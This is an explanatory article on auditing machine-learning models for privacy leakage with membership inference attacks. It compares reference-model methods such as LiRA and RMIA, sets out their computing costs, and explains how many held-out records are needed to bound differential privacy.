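# Auditing a model's privacy leakage without reference models or reserved data

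## What a membership test measures and how it becomes a privacy audit

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to fit a set of records. The finished model usually holds no copy of those records, but it can hold traces of them. Many models give more accurate or more confident answers about their training records than about similar records outside the training data. A privacy audit measures how much these traces reveal, most often with a membership inference attack, a test that uses a model's behaviour to guess whether a given record was in the training data. The strongest tests require training many extra copies of the model and having spare records from the same source that were kept out of training. Many auditors have neither the computing budget nor the spare records, so researchers have looked for ways to test without the extra copies,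 the spare records, or both.

### The membership game

In *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI*, the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a model trained on hospital records to predict when patients will be discharged. Someone who already holds other data about a person could use the model to work out whether that person's record was in the training data. This would reveal nothing else from the record, but it would show that the person had visited one of those hospitals in a certain period. The ICO considers the risk smaller for a model trained on the general population than for one trained on patients with dementia or HIV, where membership alone would reveal the diagnosis.

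The model under audit is the target model. A record in its training data is a member, and any other record is a non-member. Researchers formalize the membership test as a game. A challenger samples patient records from some population, trains the target model on them and flips a coin. If it lands heads, the challenger picks a member at random. If it lands tails, the challenger draws a new record from the same population. The tester sees the record and the model and must label the record "member" or "non-member". Over many rounds, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members labeled "member", and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members labeled "member".

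Most tests give each record a membership score, which is higher when the record looks more like a member, and label the record a member if its score is above some threshold. The simplest score is based on the model's loss, which is its error on the record. If the model predicts a patient's discharge date almost exactly, that patient's record may have been in its training data. Moving the threshold from strict to lax traces a curve of TPR against FPR. The area under that curve, the AUC, is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, and random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

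*A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to worry about membership inference even though the tester already has the record. First, membership itself can be sensitive, as in the medical studies that the earliest attacks targeted, where everyone in the case group had a rare condition. Second, membership inference is the simplest meaningful privacy attack, so it is the easiest way to detect a leak that might also allow worse attacks, such as reconstructing training records.

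The meaning of an attack's success rate depends on what the game holds fixed. Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021) set out four versions in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*. If the challenger draws new data, trains a new model and picks a new record in every round, the result describes the training algorithm on average. An owner worried about one released model keeps that model fixed and varies only the records. To measure one patient's exposure, the challenger fixes that patient's record and retrains with and without it. The strictest version also fixes the rest of the dataset, often chosen to be a bad case for privacy, and is the usual setting for auditing algorithms that carry a formal privacy guarantee. The same attack can do well in one version and badly in another, so a success rate is hard to interpret unless the version is stated.

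### Why auditors report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate

Two tests each classify 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. The cautious test has a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the careless test has rates of 55% and 50%. Both are right about 52.5% of the time, barely better than random guessing. But the cautious test flags 500 members and 10 non-members, so someone it flags is almost certainly a member. The careless test flags 5,500 members and 5,000 non-members, so being flagged by it is very weak evidence of membership.

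AUC can hide the same thing. Suppose a model has completely memorised the records of 100 of its 10,000 patients and leaks nothing about the rest. Its AUC is about 0.505, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. At an FPR of 0.1%, however, the TPR is 1.1%, eleven times what guessing would achieve. Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci (2023) argue in *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* that a real attacker wants to identify some members reliably, and so wants the highest TPR available at a low FPR such as 0.1%. According to *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026), researchers have lately converged on reporting TPR at a low FPR.

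Even a low FPR can flatter a test, because in life non-members usually far outnumber members. If p is the share of members among the people an attacker might ask about, the share of flagged people who really are members is

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR).

For the cautious test, this is 98% when p = 50%, 85% when p = 10%, and about a third when p = 1%. Jebreel and colleagues require at least 95% at p = 10% to call an attack reliable, so the cautious test would fail.

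### From attack success to a bound on privacy

Differential privacy is a guarantee about a training algorithm: adding or removing one record can change the distribution of its output only so much. Formally, a randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

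A smaller ε (epsilon) means a stronger guarantee. δ (delta) is a small allowance for outcomes that break the e^ε limit, and it is often far below 1/n for a dataset of n records.

The link to membership tests takes one substitution. Let D be the hospital's data with a certain patient and D′ the same data without that patient. Choose any test, and let S be the set of all models on which the test would call this patient a member. Then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the test's true positive rate and Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is its false positive rate, so

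TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The inequality holds for each patient and each dataset, and it therefore survives averaging over them.

Given ε and δ, the inequality limits how well any attack can do. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, no test with an FPR of 0.1% can catch more than about 0.27% of members. Gaucher and colleagues consider a dataset of n people, with ε = 1/10 and δ = 1/(10n). In that case, no attack with an FPR of at most 1/(2n) can have a two-thirds chance of correctly naming even one member. By the inequality, each member's chance of being named is at most e^0.1/(2n) + 1/(10n), or about 0.65/n. Across all n people, these chances add up to at most about 0.65, which is less than two-thirds.

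Read backwards, the same line is an audit:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

The cautious test has a true positive rate of 5% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, so ε is at least ln 50, or about 3.9, before allowing for sampling error. A δ of 0.00001 barely changes this. If the developer had claimed ε = 2, the claim would be false, because of either a bug in the code or a mistake in the proof. The careless test is equally accurate overall, but it only shows that ε is at least about 0.1.

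At an FPR of 0.1%, the largest ε that even a perfect test can demonstrate is ln 1000, about 6.9. Demonstrating a larger ε requires measuring a smaller FPR.

Gaussian differential privacy states the same kind of guarantee through a picture. Imagine two bell curves of standard deviation 1, one centred at 0 and the other at μ (mu). Someone hands over a single number from one of them and asks which. An algorithm is μ-Gaussian differentially private if telling M(D) from M(D′) is at least as hard as that, at every false positive rate. Leemann and colleagues express "as hard as" with a trade-off function, which gives the lowest false negative rate (1 − TPR) that any test can reach at each FPR. For the bell curves the best test is a simple cut-off, and the guarantee becomes

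TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ), and hence μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For the cautious test, μ is at least −1.645 + 3.090, or about 1.45. The two scales agree at this one point and part elsewhere. At an FPR of 10%, a μ of 1.45 limits any attack to a TPR of about 57%, whereas an ε of 3.9 with δ = 0 would allow 98%.

The rates in all these formulas are probabilities over repeated training runs. An auditor with a single trained model can only count test results across records, and deriving a bound from those counts requires a further argument about how records were chosen for training.

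### What an audit can report

An audit of the hospital's model might report an attack's success rate, such as "this attack caught 5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%", which describes one test in one game. It might instead report a lower bound on a privacy parameter, such as "with 95% confidence, ε is at least some value". This bound is valid only if the auditor allows for sampling error and can trust the false positive rate. Or the audit might rank patients by how exposed they seem to be. Such a risk estimate can be very useful for deciding whom to protect, but it doesn't guarantee an upper or lower bound on the risk.

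None of the three can show that a model is safe. A weak attack yields a low success rate and a lower bound near zero, whatever the true ε. The bound can fall far below the true ε because differential privacy covers every pair of datasets, however contrived, while a typical audit uses typical records. Leemann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models with ε above 5,000, or with no guarantee, were still somewhat resistant to membership attacks.

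Jebreel and colleagues worry, conversely, that these tests exaggerate the risk. They argue that an attack on a predictive model is a real threat only if the data could disclose something sensitive, the model does not overfit, its accuracy is good enough for real use, the attack is reliable, and the attack takes less computation than training the model did. They find that published attacks do not meet all these conditions together, and they warn that developers may sacrifice accuracy to defend against a weak threat. This is a good argument against treating an attack's success rate as a forecast of harm. It is much weaker against a lower bound, which checks a mathematical claim about an algorithm regardless of whether a real attacker would have the resources to run the test.

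Regulators have given developers a reason to run such tests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, says in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model built from personal data is not automatically anonymous, and so not automatically exempt from EU data protection law. To count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting personal data from the model, or of obtaining it through queries, must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average risk would hardly be enough. The board lists membership inference among the attacks to test against, though its paragraph on testing sets no pass mark. It expects records of who tested the model, when and how, and accepts that a public model may need tougher testing than one only employees can access. It also warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance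 only to the attacks in that test.

The opinion relies on anonymisation criteria from 2014, which the EDPB is now revising. Under its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026), the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. For data to be anonymous, the chance of identification must be insignificant, but it need not be zero. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026).

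In the UK, the ICO tells organisations that supply models to others to assess whether those models could reveal personal data if attacked. In *Information security and integrity*, its audit toolkit lists protection against membership inference among the expected controls. The advice is not a statutory code, according to the ICO's *About this guidance*, but the regulator's auditors use it.

### Calibration and error measurement

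For a strong and trustworthy test, an auditor needs to know, among other things, how a record would have scored had it not been in training. Finding this out is called calibration. Suppose the model's loss on a routine knee operation is 0.02, and would have been 0.03 without that patient in the data. For a patient with a rare complication, the loss is 0.9 and would have been 3.0. A test that labels a record a member whenever its loss is below 0.5 would flag the knee patient and miss the rare patient, whether or not their records were in training. But training on the record lowered the loss by 2.1 for the rare patient and only 0.01 for the knee patient, so the rare patient stands out once the test compares each loss with what it would have been. Auditors can estimate that missing number with reference models, which are extra models built like the target from known data to show how such models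 behave with or without a record. LiRA, the best-known attack of this type, relies on them.

The auditor also needs to know how often the test wrongly flags non-members. The usual way to measure this is to run the finished test on held-out data and count the false alarms. Held-out data are records from the same source as the training data that the developer kept out of training.

Poor calibration weakens the test, which makes the lower bound on ε smaller than it could have been but still true, whereas a wrong false positive rate (FPR) can make the bound false. Suppose an auditor with no held-out patients borrows some from another hospital, and their records rarely set off the test because they look unfamiliar to the model. The auditor measures an FPR of 0.1% when the real figure is 1%. With a true positive rate of 5%, the auditor will report that ε is at least 3.9, but the evidence supports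 a bound of only ln 5, about 1.6. Neither better calibration nor a method that needs no reference models would fix this error.

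## What reference models supply and what they cost

Reference models let an auditor estimate how the target model would have scored a patient if that patient's record had not been in its training data. They also increase the computation required, sometimes by a factor of more than a hundred.

### Shadow training

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues carried out the first membership inference attacks on machine-learning models in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). One target was a model that Google's cloud service had built from 10,000 Texas hospital stays to predict each patient's main procedure. The researchers could send it a record and get a probability for each of 100 procedures, but they could not see its parameters, and Google did not disclose what kind of model it was.

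They began with other hospital records, none of them in the target's training data. They drew training sets from these records and had the same Google service build ten models, which they called shadow models. Because they had chosen the training sets, they knew every shadow model's members. They sent each shadow model its own training records and labeled the outputs "in", then sent it an equal number of other records and labeled those outputs "out". They trained attack models on the labeled outputs to tell "in" from "out", one for each procedure, because a model's typical output depends heavily on the true answer. Finally, they gave the matching attack model the target's output for a patient, and it returned a probability that the patient was a member.

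Members and non-members were equally common in the test, so guessing would have been right half the time. For half of the procedures, more than 70% of the patients the attack identified as members were members, and for over 20 procedures the figure exceeded 85%. On other datasets, Shokri and colleagues used between 20 and 100 shadow models. Using more of them made the attack more accurate but required more computation, a trade-off that still exists.

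An attacker who has no records similar to the training data can generate them. One method starts from a random record and keeps changing its features until the target model assigns a high probability to some answer. The assumption is that such records resemble the training data. When the shadow models were trained only on synthetic shopping records, the attack on a Google-built model was still 90% accurate.

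The scheme's weakness is that it learns only what members look like in general, or at best among patients with the same procedure, and nothing about the particular patient. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) re-ran it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. It reached a respectable accuracy of 59.6%, but its true positive rate (TPR) was only 0.3% at a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%. A plain threshold on the loss did even worse. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which such a threshold flags first, only 48% were members, and the rest were non-members that were easy to classify.

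### The Likelihood Ratio Attack

Carlini and colleagues kept the extra models and used them to study one record at a time. In their Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), the auditor draws many random halves of a pool of records, arranged so that each record appears in half of the draws, and trains one reference model on each draw. With 256 models, 128 train with any given record and 128 without it, and the same 256 models are used for every record in the pool. The design also leaves less data for training the target model, because half the pool is held out.

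For a given record, the auditor notes the probability p that each reference model assigns to the correct answer. Probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, where no bell curve fits them, so LiRA first stretches them out:

s = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A probability of 0.73 becomes 1, and 0.97 becomes about 3.5. The auditor then fits one bell curve to the values of s from models trained with the record and another to the values from models trained without it. The membership score is the height of the "with" curve at the target model's own value, divided by the height of the "without" curve:

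Λ = N(s; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(s; μ_out, σ_out²).

Here N is the bell-curve density, and each μ and σ is the mean and standard deviation of one curve. If both curves are right, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no test based on s can have a higher true positive rate than a threshold on this ratio at the same false positive rate.

Suppose the target model's value is 3.5 for a patient with an unusual infection and also 3.5 for a patient with a routine hernia. For the infection patient, reference models average 4 when they trained on the record and 1 when they did not. For the hernia patient, the averages are 4 and 3.8. All the standard deviations are 1, so the logarithm of the ratio is

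ln Λ = [(s − μ_out)² − (s − μ_in)²] / 2.

For the infection patient, the log-likelihood ratio is (6.25 − 0.25)/2 = 3, so the observed value is about 20 times more likely if the record was in the training data than if it was not. For the hernia patient, the ratio is (0.09 − 0.25)/2 = −0.08, very slight evidence against membership. A test that used only the target model would have to treat these two patients the same.

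The spread matters as well as the averages. If the infection patient's standard deviations were 3 instead of 1, the log-ratio would drop from 3 to 1/3, because models trained without the record would often reach 3.5 by chance.

LiRA uses only one number per record from a model, and it seems to lose little by ignoring everything else. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), attacks that use only a model's outputs are nearly as effective as attacks that can inspect its parameters.

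Fitting bell curves saves computing. An auditor would need about a thousand models trained without the record to establish by counting alone that a value is a one-in-a-thousand event for non-members. Ye and colleagues had proposed such a counting test, which cannot be set to an FPR below 1/256 with 256 reference models. A fitted curve extends past the data, but the auditor has to assume that its tail has the right shape. Carlini and colleagues say that fitting curves let them match the counting approach with 400 times fewer models.

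They also measured how much each part of the attack adds. On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the plain loss threshold caught 0.0% of members. Comparing each image's loss with the average losses of models trained with and without it raised this to 1.7%. Adding the stretched scale and the bell curves raised it to 5.6%, and repeating the test on flipped and shifted copies of each image raised it to 8.4%. Models memorise more of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and there the full attack caught 27.6%. On text from Wikipedia it caught 1.4%, barely more than older methods that also used reference models.

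The distance between the two curves also shows how exposed a record would be if it were in the training data. When Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 deliberately mislabeled images to a training set, the curves for those images were much further apart than the curves for ordinary ones. An auditor can use this distance directly to rank patients by exposure.

### With and without the "with" models

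All of this describes LiRA's online version, which needs models trained on the record under test. An attacker who wants to test a new person's record after training the reference models must therefore train more. This is less of a problem for an auditor, who usually has the whole list of records at the start.

The offline version uses only models trained without the record. Its score is the share of the "without" curve that lies below the target model's value. The infection patient gets 0.994 and the hernia patient 0.38, so the offline version works in this example. But for a third patient, models might average 1.2 with the record and 1 without it. A value of 3.5 would be unusual in either case, and the log-ratio is only about 0.5. The offline score is still 0.994, the same as the infection patient's, because only the "with" curve could show that training on this record makes little difference,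 and the offline version doesn't have it.

Researchers disagree about how much weaker LiRA's offline attack is than its online one. Carlini and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the TPR fell only from 8.4% online to 7.1% offline. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2024), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, ran the published LiRA code and found the offline attack much weaker, with an AUC of 0.55 against 0.72 online. They add that two earlier papers, one of which Shokri co-wrote, show the same discrepancy. It is probably worth testing offline LiRA on a model whose training data is known before relying on it.

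### Replacing models with records

Zarifzadeh and colleagues designed their own test, the robust membership inference attack (RMIA), to work with one or two reference models. It begins with a simple ratio for each record:

r(x) = (target model's probability for the correct answer on x) / (reference models' average probability for it).

If a single reference model, trained on neither patient, gives the infection patient 0.73 and the hernia patient 0.98, their ratios are 0.97/0.73 = 1.33 and 0.97/0.98 = 0.99. The 1.33 is hard to interpret by itself, because models differ from one training run to the next and this target model may do better on everyone.

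RMIA settles this by computing the same ratio for many other records z from the population and making pairwise comparisons. The membership score is the share of those records that x beats:

score(x) = share of z for which r(x) / r(z) ≥ γ,

where γ is a margin of at least 1. With γ = 1, if 990 of 1,000 population records have ratios of 1.33 or less, the infection patient scores 0.99. The hernia patient's ratio might fall near the middle of the pack.

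RMIA uses population records to estimate how large a ratio chance alone can produce, a role played in LiRA by the spread of the "without" curve. LiRA gets that spread by testing the same record on many models. RMIA keeps its models fixed and looks up the ratios of other people's records, which takes almost no computation compared with training another model. This assumes that other records are a fair guide to the one being tested. If rare infections have far more erratic ratios than hernias, a comparison with patients in general will miss that difference, whereas LiRA's separate curves for each record would capture it.

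When none of the reference models trained on x, the average probability they assign to it is lower than the average across models in general, half of which would have trained on x. RMIA corrects for this with an estimate of how much training on a record raises its probability. The auditor tunes that estimate by attacking one of the available models with another.

In the paper's default setting, the population records are the target model's own non-members, so RMIA saves computing but still needs held-out data. It doesn't need much. On CIFAR-10, 2,500 population records, a tenth of the number of training images, gave an AUC of 0.683, compared with 0.692 for 25,000. Zarifzadeh and colleagues also argue that every attack relies on extra data when reference models are scarce. LiRA with fewer than 64 models, for instance, works best if it uses one common spread estimated from all the records instead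 of a separate spread for each.

### The computing bill

Training a reference model takes about as much computation as training the target. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (Dodd, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) reports training times for 37 combinations of image dataset and model design. Training 64 reference models for LiRA took between 1.8 and 95.8 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), with a median of 20.6 hours. Training two for RMIA took a median of 0.64 hours. The paper proposes a way to avoid this training by using only the target's own losses.

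The figure of one day on one GPU is for small models. For a 1-billion-parameter language model of the GPT-2 type, a 2019 design, Dodd and colleagues estimate that training 127 reference models would take 932 GPU-hours. They calculated this from operation counts instead of timing it, and they assumed a training set of only about half a billion tokens (word pieces). A model of that size would normally train on far more text. With 20 billion tokens, the same arithmetic gives about 35,000 GPU-hours, or four years on one GPU.

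Repeated audits also require new reference models. Suppose the hospital wants to know which of 20 versions of its discharge model, with different sizes and training settings, leaks least. At the median figure above, one model takes about 19 minutes to train, so training all 20 takes a little over six hours, while auditing them with LiRA takes 412 hours. The hospital cannot share one set of reference models among the versions, because a change in settings changes how models score every record, and the comparison only works if the reference models are trained the same way as the target. If the hospital then retrains each month on new patients, none of the old reference models will have trained on those patients, so their "with" curves will be missing. A check before each release adds another round. Dodd and colleagues consider these repeated uses even more prohibitive than a single audit.

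### What thousands of models bought

For years, the compute needed to train reference models kept researchers from running strong attacks on sizable language models. They used weak attacks instead, which often did no better than guessing, and nobody could tell whether the attacks or the models were responsible for the poor results. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-type models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on a large collection of web text. They report the results in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*.

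For each experiment they fixed a pool of texts, the largest holding about 100 million, and trained every model on a random half of it. They attacked each target with 128 reference models, so every text had about 64 models that were trained on it and about 64 that were not. They ran online LiRA on the loss itself, because the loss worked better here than the stretched scale that suits image models.

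They chose 128 reference models after a trial on a model with 140 million parameters. Going from one reference model to eight raised the AUC by 13.3%, and going from eight to 64 raised it by another 7.6%. Doubling from 128 to 256 added only 0.2%, so more computing could hardly have made the attack stronger, at least by this measure.

LiRA still did not do very well. Hayes and colleagues trained seven sizes of model under what they regard as normal conditions, using each text once and about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that a standard rule gives as the best use of a fixed computing budget. The highest AUC was 0.699, for the model with 85 million parameters, and the billion-parameter model came in at 0.553. Even among the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores against the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members and 287 were not. Members and non-members were equally common in the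 pool, so the TPR at that threshold was about 2.5 times the FPR. That ratio gives a lower bound on ε of about 0.9, even though the model was trained with no privacy protection.

LiRA does work on text. When the researchers trained the 140-million-parameter model on only about 524,000 texts, LiRA's AUC rose from 0.604 after one pass to 0.864 after two, 0.944 after three and close to 1 after thirteen. Its results were weaker under normal conditions because the models leaked less. Training for a single pass doesn't guarantee low leakage, since one pass over about a million texts gave an AUC of 0.753. The largest of these models is also tiny by current standards, so the results are little evidence of how much a frontier model leaks.

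LiRA can detect a signal that weaker attacks on language models had missed. But the signal is faint, so even a perfect substitute for reference models would often yield an AUC below 0.7.

### Mismatched models and missing recipes

A reference model is informative only if it behaves as the target would have. Suppose the auditor trains reference models on another hospital's data, where the unusual infection is common. These models handle the infection well even without the patient's record, so their "without" average is 3 instead of 1. The target's value of 3.5 is then halfway between that and the "with" average of 4, so the log-ratio is 0 and the strongest piece of evidence in the earlier example is lost. The opposite error is just as easy to make. If the target is better than the reference models, it will give high values to patients it never trained on, and they will look like members.

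Carlini and colleagues tested which mismatches between the reference models and the target lower the TPR. Training the reference models on images that did not overlap with the target's made no difference, as long as they came from the same source. Images from a different source lowered the TPR. A wrong guess about the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, hardly mattered. A similar but not identical architecture lowered the TPR only slightly, from 5% to 4% in one test on existing models built by someone else. The guess about data augmentation, meaning the ways in which training flips, shifts or partly blanks out the images, mattered most.

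Zarifzadeh and colleagues likewise found that reference models trained on a different image collection weakened every attack they tried. RMIA weakened less than LiRA, perhaps because the mismatch inflates every record's ratio and RMIA partly cancels that inflation by comparing one record with another.

An auditor inside the company can avoid most of these problems by running the company's own training code, but an outsider may not be able to. *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) describes LiRA as assuming that whoever runs it knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and has information about the distribution of the data. Shokri and colleagues got around this by buying models from the same cloud service that had built the target, which works only when outsiders can buy access to the training process. An outsider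 examining a finished language model from a company that keeps its methods private can't do this. They can guess the training method, but can't easily check the guess, because that would require comparing their reference models with the target on records whose membership in the training data is already known.

Like any other calibration error, a mismatch makes the lower bound smaller but still valid, as long as the auditor counts false alarms on proper held-out data.

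### Whether a few reference models are enough

Zarifzadeh and colleagues make the best case that an audit doesn't need 256 reference models. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, using only reference models trained without the record under test.

| Reference models | RMIA: AUC | RMIA: TPR at 0.01% FPR | Offline LiRA: AUC | Offline LiRA: TPR at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.686 | 1.19% | 0.532 | 0.48% |
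| 2 | 0.701 | 1.71% | 0.544 | 0.67% |
| 4 | 0.710 | 2.91% | 0.546 | 0.97% |
| 127 | 0.717 | 4.18% | 0.552 | 1.37% |

With one reference model, RMIA's AUC is almost as high as with 127. At a low false positive rate, though, using 127 instead of one multiplies the share of members caught by three and a half. With no reference model, a threshold on the target's loss caught 0.01% of members at an FPR of 0.01%, the same as guessing. If these rates could go straight into the formula ε ≥ ln(TPR/FPR), the bound would be 0 with no reference model, 4.8 with one and 6.0 with 127. So for image models the reply is largely right. A single reference model is enough to expose a serious leak, and the hospital with 20 candidate models could run RMIA on all of them, with two reference models each, in about 13 GPU-hours. An auditor who needs to identify as many exposed patients as possible would still want more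 reference models.

The case for RMIA is weaker on language models. Hayes and colleagues compared the online versions of RMIA and LiRA on their 140-million-parameter model. With four reference models, RMIA had the higher AUC, 0.643 against 0.594. With 64, RMIA had nearly plateaued at 0.658, and LiRA had overtaken it at 0.678. LiRA was also slightly ahead with only one or two reference models, where RMIA is supposed to have the advantage. RMIA also performed poorly at very low false positive rates (FPRs). Its score is a share of the population records, so with 10,000 records it can take only about 10,000 different values, and too many texts tie for the highest score. Hayes and colleagues conclude that RMIA needs roughly 1/FPR population records, or a million for an FPR of one in a million. On images, Zarifzadeh and colleagues had found that 250 records were enough to identify 2.2% of members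 at an FPR of 0.01%, so the requirement evidently varies with the model and the settings.

Even one reference model requires a second training run. That takes a few minutes for a small image classifier, but for a large language model it costs as much as the original training, and an auditor who doesn't have the training recipe can't do it at all. The method that works best with a single reference model also needs records that the target never trained on, which the auditor may not have.

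## Why an audit needs held-out data and what reserving it costs

An auditor can measure a test's false positive rate (FPR) only on non-members. If the hospital trained its discharge model on every patient it had, it has no non-members left, however many reference models it can train. Reserving some patients before training solves this problem, but the model then learns from fewer patients.

### Four uses for records

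Records can do four jobs in an audit, and some can do more than one.

| Job | Suitable records | Can the same records also measure the FPR? |
|---|---|---|
| Training reference models | Any from the same source, including the target's own members | Yes, if they are non-members and the reference models treat members and non-members alike |
| Fitting the attack, for example choosing its threshold | Known members and non-members | No, unless the auditor corrects for it |
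| Measuring the FPR | Non-members | This is their job |
| Serving as canaries | Records that the auditor includes in training or leaves out at random | Yes, the ones left out |

LiRA treats members and non-members alike by training half of its reference models on each record, whether or not the target trained on it. If the hospital instead trained its reference models only on the held-out patients, those models would do unusually well on the held-out patients and worse on the members. The target would then seem to do surprisingly well on the members by comparison, even if it leaked nothing.

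Records used to fit the attack are a poor measure of its errors, because fitting reduces the errors on those records. If an auditor tries 50 thresholds on the same 1,000 non-members and reports the best result, that result partly reflects chance. The auditor needs either fresh non-members or a statistical correction for the number of thresholds tried.

Canaries can be real records or artificial ones. If they are real, the developer can't train on the ones held out. Artificial canaries avoid this loss. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) has a language model write realistic but unique emails and recommends inserting them during the final model's training run. But the auditor must still act before training ends, and the audit measures leakage of the artificial emails. *PANORAMIA* (Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues, 2024) points out that specially crafted canaries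 can't show how much a model leaks about the data a contributor actually supplied.

### How many non-members an auditor needs

Suppose a test flags none of n held-out patients. If its true false positive rate is f and the patients are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − f)ⁿ. The auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any f that would make this chance less than 5%. The largest f that survives is

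f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because ln 20 is almost exactly 3. Showing that the FPR is at most 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 non-members, and that is if the test makes no mistakes on them.

The table puts this limit into the formula ε ≥ ln(TPR/FPR), taking δ as zero and the TPR as known exactly.

| Non-members, none flagged | Highest plausible FPR | Bound on ε from a perfect test | Bound on ε from a test that catches 5% of members |
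|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 8.1 | 5.1 |

With 1,000 non-members, no attack can demonstrate an ε above about 5.8 at 95% confidence, even if the model has memorised every record. *UniAud* (Liu and Xiong, 2025) gives a ceiling of 5.6 for 1,000 trials, the value obtained if the auditor splits the 5% error allowance equally between the false positive and false negative rates. Better calibration can't raise the ceiling, but the auditor can raise it by 1 with about 2.7 times as many non-members.

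Real tests make mistakes, which weakens the bound on ε further. The cautious test from earlier raised 10 false alarms among 10,000 non-members. Its true FPR could be as high as 0.18% and its true TPR as low as 4.6%. Allowing for this lowers the bound from 3.9 to about 3.2.

These numbers are large for medical data. A clinic with 2,000 dementia patients couldn't show that a test's FPR is below 0.1% even if it withheld all of them. If it withheld 200, it could show only that the FPR is below about 1.5%, and a perfect test could demonstrate an ε of at most 4.2. Rare groups within a large dataset have the same problem. If the hospital holds out 3,000 patients, 30 of whom had the unusual infection, and the test raises no false alarms among those 30, its FPR for such patients could still be almost 10%.

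Researchers rarely run into this limit because they can leave much of their data out of training. In the standard CIFAR-10 experiment, as Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) describe it in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, the target model trains on 25,000 of the 50,000 training images. The other 25,000 are enough to demonstrate an ε of about 9. But nobody would build a real product that way, and Aerni and colleagues note that training on half the data understates how accurate the model could be and probably makes it memorise more. They suggest auditing only 500 images and always training on the other 49,500. If a coin flip decides whether each audited image goes into training, about 250 stay out of any one model. This holds out only 0.5% of the data, but a single model then supports an ε of no more than about 4.4.

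### The dilemma

Kazmi and colleagues object to audits that withhold real data from training because doing so makes the model less useful, and because once a model has been trained it is "too late for removal". Their argument has three premises, which hold better in some settings than in others.

The first drawback of reserving data is that the reserved records can't improve the audited model. The developer could audit one model and then train another on all the data for release, but this would double the computing bill. The audit would also describe the training method rather than the released model, which was trained on more data and may leak more or less. Such an audit suits a claim of differential privacy but is weaker evidence about a particular model.

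A developer also can't turn a member into a non-member after training. Deleting a patient from the hospital's database doesn't change the model's parameters. Researchers have proposed "unlearning" methods that try to remove a record's influence without retraining from scratch, but a common way to check whether unlearning worked is to run a membership test. Using unlearned records to measure a membership test's errors would therefore be circular.

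The last premise is that some auditors have no non-members at all. In one case that Kazmi and colleagues consider, several hospitals train a model together, and one wants to know how much the model leaks about its own patients. That hospital knows many members, but it may have contributed every record it had. Outsiders who examine a large language model are often in the same position. They can find likely members, such as old Wikipedia pages, but the developer may never have published a test set or even kept one.

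There seems to be no published measurement of how much accuracy a model loses when an auditor withholds real records from its training. Kazmi and colleagues state that there is a loss but give no figure. The nearest evidence concerns other interventions. *Beyond Membership* (2025) reports that adding canaries had no discernible effect on its models' usefulness, but this result doesn't measure the effect of removing patients' records. *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024), which describes a tool for marking one's own data to detect its use, mentions a larger drop in accuracy when less of that data goes into training.

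Without measurements of how much reserving data hurts a model, the best guide is the share of data withheld. Reserving 3,000 records from a database of a million withholds 0.3%, and the loss is probably too small to notice. The same number is 30% of the hospital's 10,000 patients and more than the dementia clinic's total. The dilemma is therefore serious for small datasets and for models that already exist, but a developer with plenty of data can mostly avoid it by planning the audit before training.

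### Whether the ordinary test set is enough

Most developers already set aside a test set to measure accuracy, so an audit often needs no extra data. CIFAR-10 comes with 10,000 test images, enough to demonstrate an ε of about 8. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024), a review of membership attacks on language models, recommends using random test splits where they exist. It adds that planning such a split before training is feasible even for expensive models, because it takes only one training run. The developers of several open language models, including Pythia and OLMo, have released their random test splits.

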